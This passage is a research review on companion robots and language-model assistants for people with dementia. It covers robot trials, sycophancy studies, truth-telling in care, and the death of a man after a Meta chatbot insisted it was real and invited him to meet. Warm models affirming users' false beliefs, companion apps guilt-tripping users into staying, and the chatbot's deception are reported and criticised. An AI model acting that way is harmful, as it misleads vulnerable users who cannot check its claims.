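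Moyle and colleagues also found that the novelty wore off. Paro gave people more pleasure than usual care did, but the difference fell from 6.62 in the first week to 4.13 in the fifth and 2.19 in the tenth. Paro also gave more pleasure than the toy in the first week, with a difference of 5.51, but this was no longer significant by the fifth week. A researcher who stopped after a week would have concluded that the robotics made people happier. Each person had only three sessions with each version of Ryan.

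Two smaller comparisons with toys fit this pattern. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a study in which 30 residents with dementia interacted with either Paro or a stuffed lion, and those with Paro talked to it more than the others talked to the lion. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents* cites a pilot that had residents try both a robotic cat and a plush toy and found no significant effect on agitation.

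Even the comparison with the toy provides little evidence about emotional adaptation. Paro moves, cries and responds to touch, sound and light, but as Abdollahi and colleagues point out, it cannot perceive emotion. It reacts to a stroke in much the same way whether the person is content or grieving. The trial tested whether a responsive object is better than an unresponsive one, not whether a device should estimate its user's mood.

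### Robots at home and in day centres

Trials outside care homes have mostly compared a robot with ordinary activities. *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia* (Liang, Piroth and colleagues, 2017) recruited 30 people with dementia and their caregivers in New Zealand. Half had group sessions with the robot Paro at a day centre for six weeks and also kept one at home. The others did the centre's usual quizzes, bingo and exercises.

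At the day centre, people with Paro smiled in 82% of observations, against 57% in the other group, and talked to staff in 47%, against 26%. But the researchers ran the Paro sessions themselves and demonstrated how to stroke its flippers, so some of the extra conversation may have been with or about the researchers. The groups did not differ significantly in agitation, stress hormones or blood pressure. The people who responded well to Paro had much better cognitive scores than the rest, averaging 43 out of 100 compared with 13, so average results can hide the users for whom the robot does nothing.

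Depressive symptoms improved in both groups during the six weeks. After the researchers took Paro away, the average depression score in its group rose from 4.8 to 7.8, while the other group's barely changed. Liang and colleagues suggest that Paro had improved people's mood and that removing it reversed this. Losing something they had grown fond of could also have made people feel worse than before. Only 13 people were left in the Paro group, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

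In the newest trial, Steven Albert and colleagues gave robotic cats and dogs to older people living at home (*Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Psychiatric News Alert, 2025). They enrolled 50 older people, 24 of them with dementia, and their caregivers. Half received a pet of their choice immediately, and the rest received one after four weeks. Positive-emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 in the first group and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 in the second. Negative emotions fell slightly in both groups, with no difference between them.

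Caregivers supplied all these scores and knew who had a robot pet, so they may have been inclined to see those users as happier. Some of the benefit also seems to have come from other people, because even users who didn't interact much with their pets showed them to visitors. A stuffed animal might start some of the same conversations, and the researchers recommend comparing robot pets with stuffed animals in the next trial.

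### What the pooled trials add

The two most recent meta-analyses differ on which benefit is statistically significant. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that robots reduced agitation by 0.36 standard deviations compared with usual care (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.56). It also found less anxiety, but no significant effect on depression, quality of life or neuropsychiatric symptoms as a whole.

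*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* reports almost the opposite. Its estimate is significant for neuropsychiatric symptoms but not for agitation (0.32, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.71). The two analyses have very similar estimates for agitation, but this one uses a more cautious method for small numbers of trials, which widens the interval enough to include zero. Its result for neuropsychiatric symptoms is fragile, losing significance in five of the six cases where the researchers left out a single trial. They rate the certainty of that result as low and of all the others as very low.

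A modest reduction in agitation is therefore plausible, but there is less evidence for a lasting improvement in people's lives. An earlier analysis by Ong and colleagues, summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, found that positive mood rose by 0.43 standard deviations while depression and quality of life hardly changed. This could be because people enjoy the robot while it is there but feel much the same as before once it is gone.

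Pooling more trials of this kind would not show whether emotional adaptation helps users. Every agitation trial in the 2026 analysis used Paro. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between animal and humanoid robots, but a robot's shape does not show whether it responded to its users' feelings.

### Assistants based on language models

Language models let a robot respond to what a person has just said instead of choosing from a script like Ryan's. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews such robots. In a geriatric day-care unit, Blavette and colleagues' robot scored 15.4 out of 30 for acceptability. After they improved it and added a language model, it scored 22.5 and less often failed to understand people. Users evidently preferred a robot that could follow a conversation, a benefit of better language that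 doesn't require emotion recognition.

A more human-looking device was not always easier to use. Qiu and colleagues describe a comparison by Lima and colleagues of a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot in dementia care. People talked readily to all three, but the robot took more effort because they had to remember what to call it.

Some newer robots try to respond to emotion. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes one that talks with people about their own photographs. At each turn, the robot sends the language model GPT-4o up to three pictures of the user's face, along with a transcript and a profile from the caregiver. The model then writes a reply that takes the face into account, without having to name an emotion.

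Eleven people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia used this robot in 2025. The study compared two sets of hardware, both with the emotional features on, so it can't show what those features contributed. A study could easily withhold the pictures of the face in half the sessions and keep everything else the same. GPT-4o, which generated the robot's replies, also rated the emotional tone of what users said, so the study relied partly on the model to assess the effect of its own replies. The planned evaluation of Paul's robot has the same weakness.

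According to Qiu and colleagues, many studies of language-model robots last a single session and don't compare the robot with a scripted device or a human helper. Some evaluations of systems intended for people with dementia included no one with dementia. Nadeeshani and colleagues' study of general-purpose voice assistants doesn't show whether emotional adaptation helps people with intellectual disabilities.

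### When the device upsets people

Researchers have recorded some bad reactions to robots, but their studies seldom show what caused them. Qiu and colleagues report that older adults in a study by Huseynzade and colleagues generally saw an android as a good listener, but that its occasional mismatched emotions disrupted the rapport. The robot Ryan interrupted people because its speech software treated their long pauses as the end of a sentence, and a sympathetic remark is unlikely to feel sympathetic if it interrupts someone.

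Paro has also annoyed some people. One participant in Liang and colleagues' study pushed it away, irritated by its noises, and another kept switching it off at home. In the first and fifth weeks of the large Australian trial, residents with Paro showed more anger than those receiving usual care. Videos showed that the anger was not directed at Paro. Some were angry because it had interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling it, or because somebody took it away.

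None of this shows that emotional adaptation itself distresses people, but the studies could easily have missed such distress. Average mood scores can obscure one person's distress, and Qiu and colleagues note that few studies report how often a robot failed or a human had to step in. The users most likely to be hurt by a misplaced "I'm sorry to hear that!" may also be the least able to explain what upset them.

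### A trial that could settle it

A decisive trial would give each person three versions of one assistant:

- a friendly version that smiles and speaks warmly at suitable points in the conversation but ignores the user's mood;
- a version that adapts to the software's estimate of the user's mood;
- a version that adapts in the same way to the judgement of a trained carer, who watches through the camera and selects the emotion.

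The third version would show whether a disappointing result came from poor emotion recognition or from adaptation itself. Participants would have to know beforehand that a person might be watching.

Each participant would use each version for two weeks, in random order, and go through the whole cycle twice. That takes 12 weeks, long enough for the novelty to fade, and repeating the cycle helps separate the effects of the versions from the progress of the illness. Participants would use the friendly version for a while beforehand to get used to the device. The supplier would also have to keep the same language model throughout, since an update could change the assistant's manner more than the adaptation does.

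Comparing people with themselves makes such a trial affordable. The number of participants needed to compare two versions is roughly

n = 2(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between a person's scores with the two versions. The other numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Paro's advantage over usual care in pleasure was 0.20, and adaptation alone might well add less than that. If d is 0.2 and r is 0.7, the trial needs about 118 people. If each person used only one version, it would need 392 per version. With ten people, as in the Ryan study, the same formula gives a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 0.7.

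Users should choose what counts as success in a trial. Before it starts, each person would pick one or two aims, with pictures and a trusted friend to help if needed. One man might want to wash without feeling told off, a woman with Down's syndrome might want to get ready for work without her mother's help, and someone else might want company in the evening or to be left in peace after lunch. Every week, each person would say whether their aims were going much worse, worse, the same, better or much better. Researchers could then combine the answers even though the aims differed.

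For people who can't choose an aim or answer questions, someone who knows them well could propose an aim based on what they visibly enjoy or avoid. Researchers should analyse the results for this group separately, because a tired carer may sincerely choose "calmer in the evenings" for a person who would have chosen more visitors. Observers who don't know which version of the assistant is in use could judge videos of the user with the assistant's voice removed. The assistant's own estimates of the user's emotions should not count as an outcome.

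Researchers should also record every time someone refuses a session, covers the camera, or becomes upset just after the assistant expresses an emotion. Qiu and colleagues call for researchers to register such comparisons in advance, which would stop them choosing the most flattering outcome later. Researchers should also state in the plan whether people may keep the assistant when the trial ends, given what happened when the New Zealand researchers took Paro away.

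Before anyone sees the data, users should say how much improvement would make the monitoring worthwhile to them. The results would then point to different decisions:

| Compared with the friendly version | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| Both adaptive versions help enough | Offer adaptation to people who want it |
| Only the version guided by a carer helps enough | Improve the emotion recognition before selling it |
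| Neither helps enough | Keep the friendly manner and remove the emotion sensing |
| Some people benefit and others become distressed | Let each person try both and keep the one they prefer |

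## Whether warmth makes an assistant less truthful

If a friendly manner helps users as much as emotional adaptation does, designers can leave out the camera, but they will still have to make sure that the friendly answers are true. Suppose a man with dementia says sadly that his daughter hasn't visited for weeks, although she came yesterday. An assistant could reply, "It sounds as if you're missing her," which responds to his feeling and is probably right. It could also reply, "It must be hard that she hasn't come for so long," which sounds just as kind but confirms his mistake, and he may be cold to her when she next phones.

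The second reply is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Training is probably one cause, because developers often ask people to rate a model's answers and then train it towards the ones they prefer, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Responding to users' emotions could be another. If an assistant's software counts a calmer face as a success, the assistant will come to favour agreement, because agreeing with people usually calms them faster than correcting them.

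An assistant can affirm a false belief without explicitly agreeing with it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites research in which models accommodated users' assumptions instead of challenging them. If a retired man asks which bus he should catch to work and the assistant gives him a bus number, its answer implies that he still has a job. The same paper cites evidence that a chatbot and its user can reinforce each other's false beliefs over a long conversation.

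Such agreement does more harm when the user can't check the answer. The man who has forgotten his daughter's visit has no reason to doubt a reply that confirms what he already thinks.

### Training models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmth itself makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They checked a sample of 50 rewritten replies. They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller language models on the rewritten replies, which were meant to teach the models a warmer style but no new facts.

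The researchers gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The medical questions were exam questions reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a brother or a daughter.

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the subject. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any subject and so presumably describes particular models and conditions.

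Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark that the user was feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what they added:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
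| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model rejected the claim, while the warm one called it an "intriguing piece of history" and added that many people believe it.

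The result for sadness is worrying for affect-sensitive assistants, because many of them are designed to detect sadness and respond warmly. A device that detects a sad face and reports it to a warm language model could create the conditions in which these models made the most mistakes. This is a guess, since the study used typed statements of emotion rather than faces.

Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

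As their most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may also have differed in ways other than warmth.

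Nobody with a cognitive disability took part in the study. The messages were test questions with a sentence or two attached, and real users may rarely combine a sad remark, a mistaken belief and a factual question. The study therefore can't show how often a person with dementia would get a wrong answer, or what they would do with it.

The study also doesn't show that every warm assistant must be inaccurate. The researchers used one common method to train the models to be warm. When they instead instructed three models to be warm, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, though it reached 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs. The researchers suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Nobody knows yet how well this would work. Some kinds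 of warmth don't put accuracy at risk. For example, an actor can record "Please pick up the soap" in a gentler voice without changing what the sentence means.

### Correcting, validating and lying in dementia care

Ibrahim and colleagues could count every failure to correct a user as a mistake because they asked about facts such as the shape of the Earth. In dementia care, a correction can do harm. A woman who hears that her husband is dead may grieve as if for the first time, then forget by evening and ask for him again.

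The traditional approach is reality orientation, in which carers remind people of facts such as the date and their location, and correct their mistakes. National Elf Service's *Reality orientation and skills training may improve cognition in dementia* discusses a 2013 review and warns readers against drawing hasty conclusions. Even if reality orientation improves scores on cognitive tests, that wouldn't show that repeatedly telling a widow her husband has died is kind or useful.

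Validation means responding to the feeling behind a false belief without correcting the belief. Naomi Feil developed a therapy based on this idea between 1963 and 1980. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found only three randomised trials of it, with 116 patients in total. In one, patients given the therapy behaved better after six weeks than those given usual care. In another, patients given the therapy were less depressed after a year than those given ordinary social contact. The reviewers judged this too little evidence to tell whether the therapy works. The trials also tested whole programmes, so they don't show whether a single validating reply comforts someone.

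Therapeutic lying, which means telling someone an untruth to spare them distress, is very common. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites research in which more than 90% of carers occasionally lied to the person they cared for. The Institute of Public Health's *Therapeutic lying and approaches to dementia care in Ireland* found that professional codes forbid ever lying to patients, but that health professionals, family carers and people with dementia accept it in some circumstances.

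Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected lying with intent to deceive, but they thought a "good lie" or "white lie" could be acceptable. The exact line between the two is hard to see, because a white lie about a dead husband comforts his widow only if she believes it. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, point out that it is mostly caregivers and researchers who have decided when deception is acceptable, with little direct input from the people being deceived.

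Most studies rely on what carers remember saying. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) used direct observation. The lead researcher worked as a nurse on two English dementia wards and wrote down what staff said. In 338 hours she recorded 250 untruths from 63 staff, counting anything short of the whole truth, including jokes that deceived nobody. When one patient kept calling for their mother, a healthcare assistant said confidently that she was at home and fine, and the patient didn't ask again. Another patient refused her painkillers, and an irritated nurse told her that her daughter had rung to say she must have them. The patient let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth but later spat them out.

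Murray and colleagues concluded that patients' reactions depended more on how and why staff told a lie than on its content. Patients reacted well when the staff who lied were kind and wanted to meet their needs. But the study recorded only visible reactions and didn't compare lies with equally kind truthful replies. The patient who wanted a mother might have settled equally well if the assistant had sat down and asked about her.

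The finding also does little to justify lying by machines. Software can copy a reassuring tone, but if critics of simulated care are right, it has no concern for the patient. It may also fail to detect when a lie has gone wrong, and it can repeat the same lie to thousands of people.

The most detailed guidance comes from an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a UK charity. The inquiry's panel of 21 included two people with dementia. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) describes five kinds of response, from most to least truthful: telling the whole truth, looking for another meaning in what the person says, distracting them, going along with their belief, and lying. It recommends that carers start as near to the whole truth as they can, move away from it only to prevent unnecessary distress, and lie outright only in extreme circumstances, to avoid physical or psychological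 harm. The panel did not want carers to prevent all distress, because sadness and disappointment are part of adult life.

### A widow asks when her husband will be home

Kirtley and Williamson follow one example through several of these responses. Nora, who has dementia, asks where her husband John is. John is dead. Suppose that she puts the question to an assistant in her kitchen, and asks when he will be home:

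| Reply | What it tells her | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| "John died four years ago, Nora." | The truth | Fresh grief, perhaps again tomorrow |
| "He'll be home at six." | A falsehood | Calm until six, then worry and another lie |
| "You're thinking about John. How did you two meet?" | Nothing about where he is | Comfort, or annoyance at not getting an answer |

The correction can sometimes be made kindly. In one version of Nora's story, staff took her to her room and went gently through photographs and stories of John's life, including his funeral. She grieved, but she also felt some relief because she no longer had to search for him. This took time, privacy and someone to stay with her. A smart speaker can't physically comfort her after telling her that John is dead.

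The lie may work for an hour, but Nora might cook for two or stand at the window from half past five. If her daughter tells her the truth, Nora has to decide whether her daughter or the assistant is deceiving her. The panel asked families and staff to keep their responses consistent for this kind of reason, which would be very hard if an assistant made up its own comforting stories. Kirtley and Williamson also warn that people with paranoid beliefs often look for evidence that others are lying to them.

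The third reply is the best one to start with. It contains nothing false, and Nora's answer may show why she is asking. She might want company, a hug, or someone to talk to about the children. If she is afraid of being alone in the house after dark, a phone call to her daughter would help more than a conversation about her wedding.

However, a reply can be dishonest without stating anything false. "He isn't here at the moment" is literally true, but it suggests that John will be back. Software that checked each sentence only for factual errors would not flag it.

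Nora may also ask directly, "Is John dead?" Changing the subject would then be evasive, and saying no would be a lie about something she has a right to know. I think the assistant should tell her gently that he has died and call someone who can be with her. Some people would disagree. Alzheimers NZ's *When someone asks for mum* suggests that stepping into the person's reality for a while is sometimes kindest. Nora could decide part of this herself while her dementia is mild. Kirtley and Williamson recommend asking people in advance how they feel about truth-telling and recording the answer with their other wishes.

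Language models can draft validating replies, but experts don't always want to use them. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026), 14 dementia-care experts talked to a simulated patient. At each turn, a model offered four replies, one based on validation, but the experts wrote their own in 54.5% of turns. They may have found the suggestions poor or just preferred their own words. The study didn't test any of the replies on real patients.

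The case for comforting lies is weaker for people who will remember them. *The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* shows that such lies are also debated in the care of people with intellectual disabilities. If a woman with Down's syndrome is told that her father is on holiday when he has died, she may well ask the next month why he hasn't come back, and by then she will have missed his funeral.

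### The same woman asks about her tablets

Suppose Nora now says anxiously, "I've had my tablets, haven't I?" She is expressing an emotion and a belief that may be false, the combination that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models handled so badly. If the assistant agrees and is wrong, she misses a dose. If it tells her to take them and she already has, she takes a double dose. Asking how she feels about her tablets is harmless but doesn't help her.

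Here the assistant must put the facts first and say when it doesn't know them. It could say, "I'm not sure whether you've had this morning's tablets. Please don't take any more until I've asked Anna," and then call Anna, her daughter. It can use a warm voice as long as it still states the uncertainty and the instruction.

The two questions differ less in subject than in what Nora will do with the answer. If she puts on her coat at midnight to look for John, talking about how they met is no longer enough, and the assistant needs to fetch someone. Both questions can also come up at once. Nora might say that John will give her the tablets when he gets home. The assistant can't leave her waiting for him, but it doesn't have to announce his death then. If Anna is looking after the tablets today, it can say so.

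Human carers sometimes mislead people about medicine too. A nurse in Murray and colleagues' study gave a patient paracetamol as "a little drink", and the patient accepted it. Kirtley and Williamson set conditions for using an untruth to get someone to accept care. If the person can make the decision, carers must tell the truth and respect a refusal. Otherwise, before using an untruth, they must try alternatives, show that doing nothing would cause considerable harm, and agree the plan with family and colleagues. An assistant can't meet these conditions by itself, so it shouldn't disguise medicine on its own initiative.

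### Advice to staff about fictional bus stops

Sycophantic advice to carers can also affect people with dementia. Some care homes have put up fake bus stops. Residents who want to leave may wait there instead of walking out, and often become calmer. Kirtley and Williamson's panel called such features "environmental lies" and said homes should avoid them. Others defend them as gentler than drugs or locked doors.

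Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four language models about these bus stops in five ways. The first question was neutral, and the second asked for arguments on both sides. In the third, a nurse who had heard that bus stops work well asked if this was true. In the fourth, the user described agitated residents and asked whether the model would recommend a bus stop. In the last, an experienced ward manager said her team was in favour and asked for help introducing one. Each model answered each question five times, giving 100 responses.

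Another model scored the responses from 0 to 7, with a point for each of seven things a good answer should do. These included mentioning the deception, calling for an assessment of each resident, suggesting honest alternatives first, and warning against using the bus stop mainly to save staff time. The average scores were:

| Question | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
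|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Both sides | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| "Is that true?" | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| "Would you recommend it?" | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| "Can you help?" | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Quality tended to fall as the question made it clearer which answer the user wanted, and the correlation was significant for all four models. But three of the models did better on the fourth question than on the third, and scores were by far the lowest on the last.

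Also, the manager in the last question asks for help implementing the idea, not whether it is sound, so models may have missed some points by reading the request narrowly rather than through sycophancy. Kolb acknowledges that they may also have accepted the user's claim of good results elsewhere. Even so, a good adviser would mention the deception before explaining where to put the bench, and Mistral Large almost never earned a point.

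The scoring is another weakness. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models tested, and no human experts checked its scores. The study also covers only one topic. Most importantly, it tested advice to staff, so it doesn't show how a model would answer a resident who asks when the bus is coming.

Kolb advises asking neutral questions, such as what the ethical considerations are, and not treating a model's agreement as evidence that a plan is good. A ward manager can follow that advice, but a resident with dementia can't reasonably be expected to, so an assistant for residents has to be reliable however they phrase a question.

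### Keeping the tone separate from the facts

One solution is to take safety-critical facts from verified records instead of having the language model generate them. *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias manage calendars and to-do lists. A caregiver verifies the records of facts such as medications and allergies, and neither the user nor the assistant can change them in conversation. When someone asks about an allergy, the software builds its reply from the record. It also checks requests against the records, so it can reject a to-do item that conflicts with a known allergy. If a request is unclear, the assistant asks a clarifying question instead of guessing.

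This would stop the assistant from agreeing with Nora that she isn't allergic to penicillin just because she sounds upset. But the accuracy of the records depends on the caregiver. If Anna forgets to enter a new prescription, the assistant will confidently give an outdated answer. When a user disputes a record, telling the caregiver would be safer than assuming that the user is confused.

A list of prescriptions also can't show whether Nora took her tablets this morning. The assistant would need a log of doses, perhaps from a pillbox that records when somebody opens it. Even that wouldn't prove she swallowed them, as the case of the patient who spat out her painkillers shows.

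The evidence for AI-Care is still slight. In a pilot, four women with mild to moderate dementia, averaging 84 years old, used it to add a to-do item and a calendar entry and to check their allergies. They rated it 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.5 for likability. The pilot didn't include questions about medication, and the high trust rating doesn't show that AI-Care deserves that trust.

Designers could combine such records with a warm manner by keeping the factual sentence fixed and letting the language model write only the words around it. A final check would confirm that the fact was still there and that the rest of the reply did not contradict it, since a model could add "but I'm sure you're right" after an accurate answer.

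Research suggests that many older adults would welcome both parts. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults illustrated stories in which a voice assistant explained its reminders and alerts. Participants preferred a more agreeable manner whether the explanation drew on past conversations or on home sensors. In emergencies, they particularly valued explanations based on current sensor readings. A related paper by the same researchers, *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (2026), found that agreeableness didn't change how intelligent the assistant seemed. The researchers take this to mean that social tone and competence are separate, but the finding is about listeners' judgements. Ibrahim and colleagues' results show that the two can be linked inside a model.

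In an earlier study, *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people with mild cognitive impairment and 11 of their partners about similar stories. Participants liked warm explanations that recalled earlier conversations for everyday reminders, but wanted short, direct ones in an emergency. "If she's too sweet to me when my kitchen may be on fire," one man with mild impairment said, he would be "pretty mad". A woman whose husband had once left the stove on worried that repeated, overly polite warnings would make him feel worse about himself.

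Mood mattered too. Another man with mild impairment said that after a hard day he wouldn't want a checklist, and that someone crying in a crisis shouldn't get "a hard fact". His comment is the strongest argument in the study for sensing emotion, but following it would be risky if there really were smoke in the kitchen. A different participant suggested that the assistant state the fact first and then say something gentler, which avoids the problem.

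These preferences all concern imagined situations, and none of the studies tested whether people noticed when a pleasant explanation was wrong. One man with mild impairment, whose watch often gave false readings when he sweated, did ask whether the assistant would know when a reading was wrong. The suggested solution was for the assistant to report the high heart rate, say that the watch had been unreliable before, and ask him if he felt all right.

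## Attachment, dependence and loss of the assistant

The man who wanted his assistant to know when his watch was wrong relied on a device without giving up his own judgement. Other people grow fond of an assistant, and a few neglect their friends for it or can't cope when they lose it. All of them may talk to it every day, so a carer can't tell from daily use alone who is in trouble.

### Telling reliance and attachment from dependence

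Useful reliance means letting the assistant do something that the user would otherwise do badly or not at all. Attachment is an emotional bond, and it can be harmless or even the best thing about the device. Dependence is reliance that harms the user, displaces other support, or makes losing the assistant damaging. A carer might look for these signs:

| | Everyday signs | When the assistant is off for a day |
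|---|---|---|
| Useful reliance | Uses it for particular tasks, gets more done, sees people as often as before | Accepts a written note or a phone call instead |
| Attachment | Greets it, looks for it, shows it to visitors | Misses it, but cheers up in other company |
| Dependence | Turns down visits or loses sleep to stay with it, hides how much they use it, follows it against everyone else's advice | Misses medicine, stops eating, or stays distressed for days |

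All these signs have other possible explanations. A woman with dementia may ask for her robot cat twenty times in a morning because she keeps forgetting the answer, and a man who turns down visits may be depressed or going deaf, so a carer needs to know how the person behaved before getting the assistant. A day without the assistant is informative only if the user has agreed to it and somebody else gives the reminders.

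The last part of the definition can apply to someone whose behaviour is entirely healthy. For example, a woman who washes on her own with the help of spoken prompts may need a carer every morning if the assistant's supplier goes bankrupt. The remedy is a backup, such as a neighbour who knows her routine, rather than less use of the prompts.

### Why attachment grows and what normally limits it

Human friends are sometimes asleep, bored or busy with their own troubles, which pushes people to seek company from more than one person. A chatbot is available at any hour and never turns the conversation to problems of its own. If it also praises the user and remembers what she said last week, she has little reason to call anyone else.

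Some companies deliberately add to users' dependence. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies tried to keep the user talking, for instance by making them feel guilty about leaving. In its analysis of a chatbot bill, the California Legislature warned that such tactics can deepen dependency in lonely people. It also described a 17-year-old autistic boy in Texas who became increasingly isolated after forming a strong attachment to a chatbot. His parents tried to limit his use. The chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to cut himself, and he lost about 20 pounds.

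Most adults have some protection against becoming too attached to an assistant. They remember that it is software, notice how much time they have spent with it, and wonder why it never visits them. Memory loss weakens all of these checks. A woman who forgets her daughter's visits may also believe that only the assistant keeps her company. A user with poor judgement may remember what a chatbot told him but not see why he should doubt it. Warm models tend to agree with mistaken users, which makes both problems worse.

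Forgetting might also prevent attachment, since someone who meets the robot each week as if for the first time has less shared history with it. But carers can't count on this, because people with dementia can keep the feeling of a relationship after forgetting the facts about it.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025, a cognitively impaired man left home at night because a chatbot had invited him to meet, and he did not return. The chatbot was a general one on Facebook Messenger, not an assistive device, and had no part in his care. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the case for Reuters from his family's account and the chat transcript.

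Thongbue Wongbandue was 76 and lived in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had been a chef until a stroke in 2017, after which he never regained the concentration to cook professionally or at home. Apart from seeing his wife and children, he socialised mainly on Facebook, where he stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

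The chatbot was "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created as a supportive older sister. Its predecessor used the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. Wongbandue's first message to it was just the letter "T", apparently a typing mistake. He then called it his sister and invited it to visit him. The chatbot turned the conversation towards romance and said its feelings for him went beyond sisterly love. He had told it that he'd had a stroke and was confused. He never asked for romantic roleplay, and he responded to its declaration by suggesting they meet first and see.

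The chatbot then offered to come to New Jersey. Wongbandue said he could visit it instead, and asked repeatedly whether it was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It gave him a New York address and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

On 25 March he packed a suitcase and told Linda he was visiting a friend. She pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city, and she suspected that someone meant to rob him. She put their daughter Julie on the phone to him, took him on an errand, and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. At 8:45 p.m. he set off for the station at a jog. The family watched the tag travel about two miles and stop near a car park at Rutgers University, where he fell. He wasn't breathing when the ambulance arrived. He died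 on 28 March after three days on life support, and his death certificate lists the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck.

The transcript proves that the chatbot claimed to be real, proposed a meeting and gave an address, but it doesn't show why he fell. He was hurrying in the dark with luggage, his health was already poor, and Horwitz reports no witness. He was very likely on his way to meet the chatbot, but this is an inference from the invitation and from the fact that his family knew of no friend in New York. Julie thinks he probably wouldn't have believed that a woman was waiting if the chatbot hadn't insisted it was real, and she may well be right, although this can't be tested now.

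Incident databases differ on what caused the death. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an AI-generated entry, states that the system "directly contributed" to the death. It also attributes the accident to the false address, but the man fell long before the address could have mattered. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* uses the more cautious phrase "linked to".

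Meta labeled the chatbot as AI. It put a warning at the top of the chat that the messages were generated by AI and that some might be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the chatbot's name, beside a blue check mark that Meta uses to signal an authentic profile. A user also has to know what the letters mean. Linda, a retired nurse, replied "It's a what?" when her daughter Julie found the messages and told her that the chatbot, Billie, was an AI.

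Wongbandue overlooked a label, but more importantly, he doubted the chatbot, asked it several times whether it was real, and got a false answer in the same friendly tone he had come to trust. His family couldn't correct this because they didn't know a chatbot was involved and were warning him against visiting a stranger.

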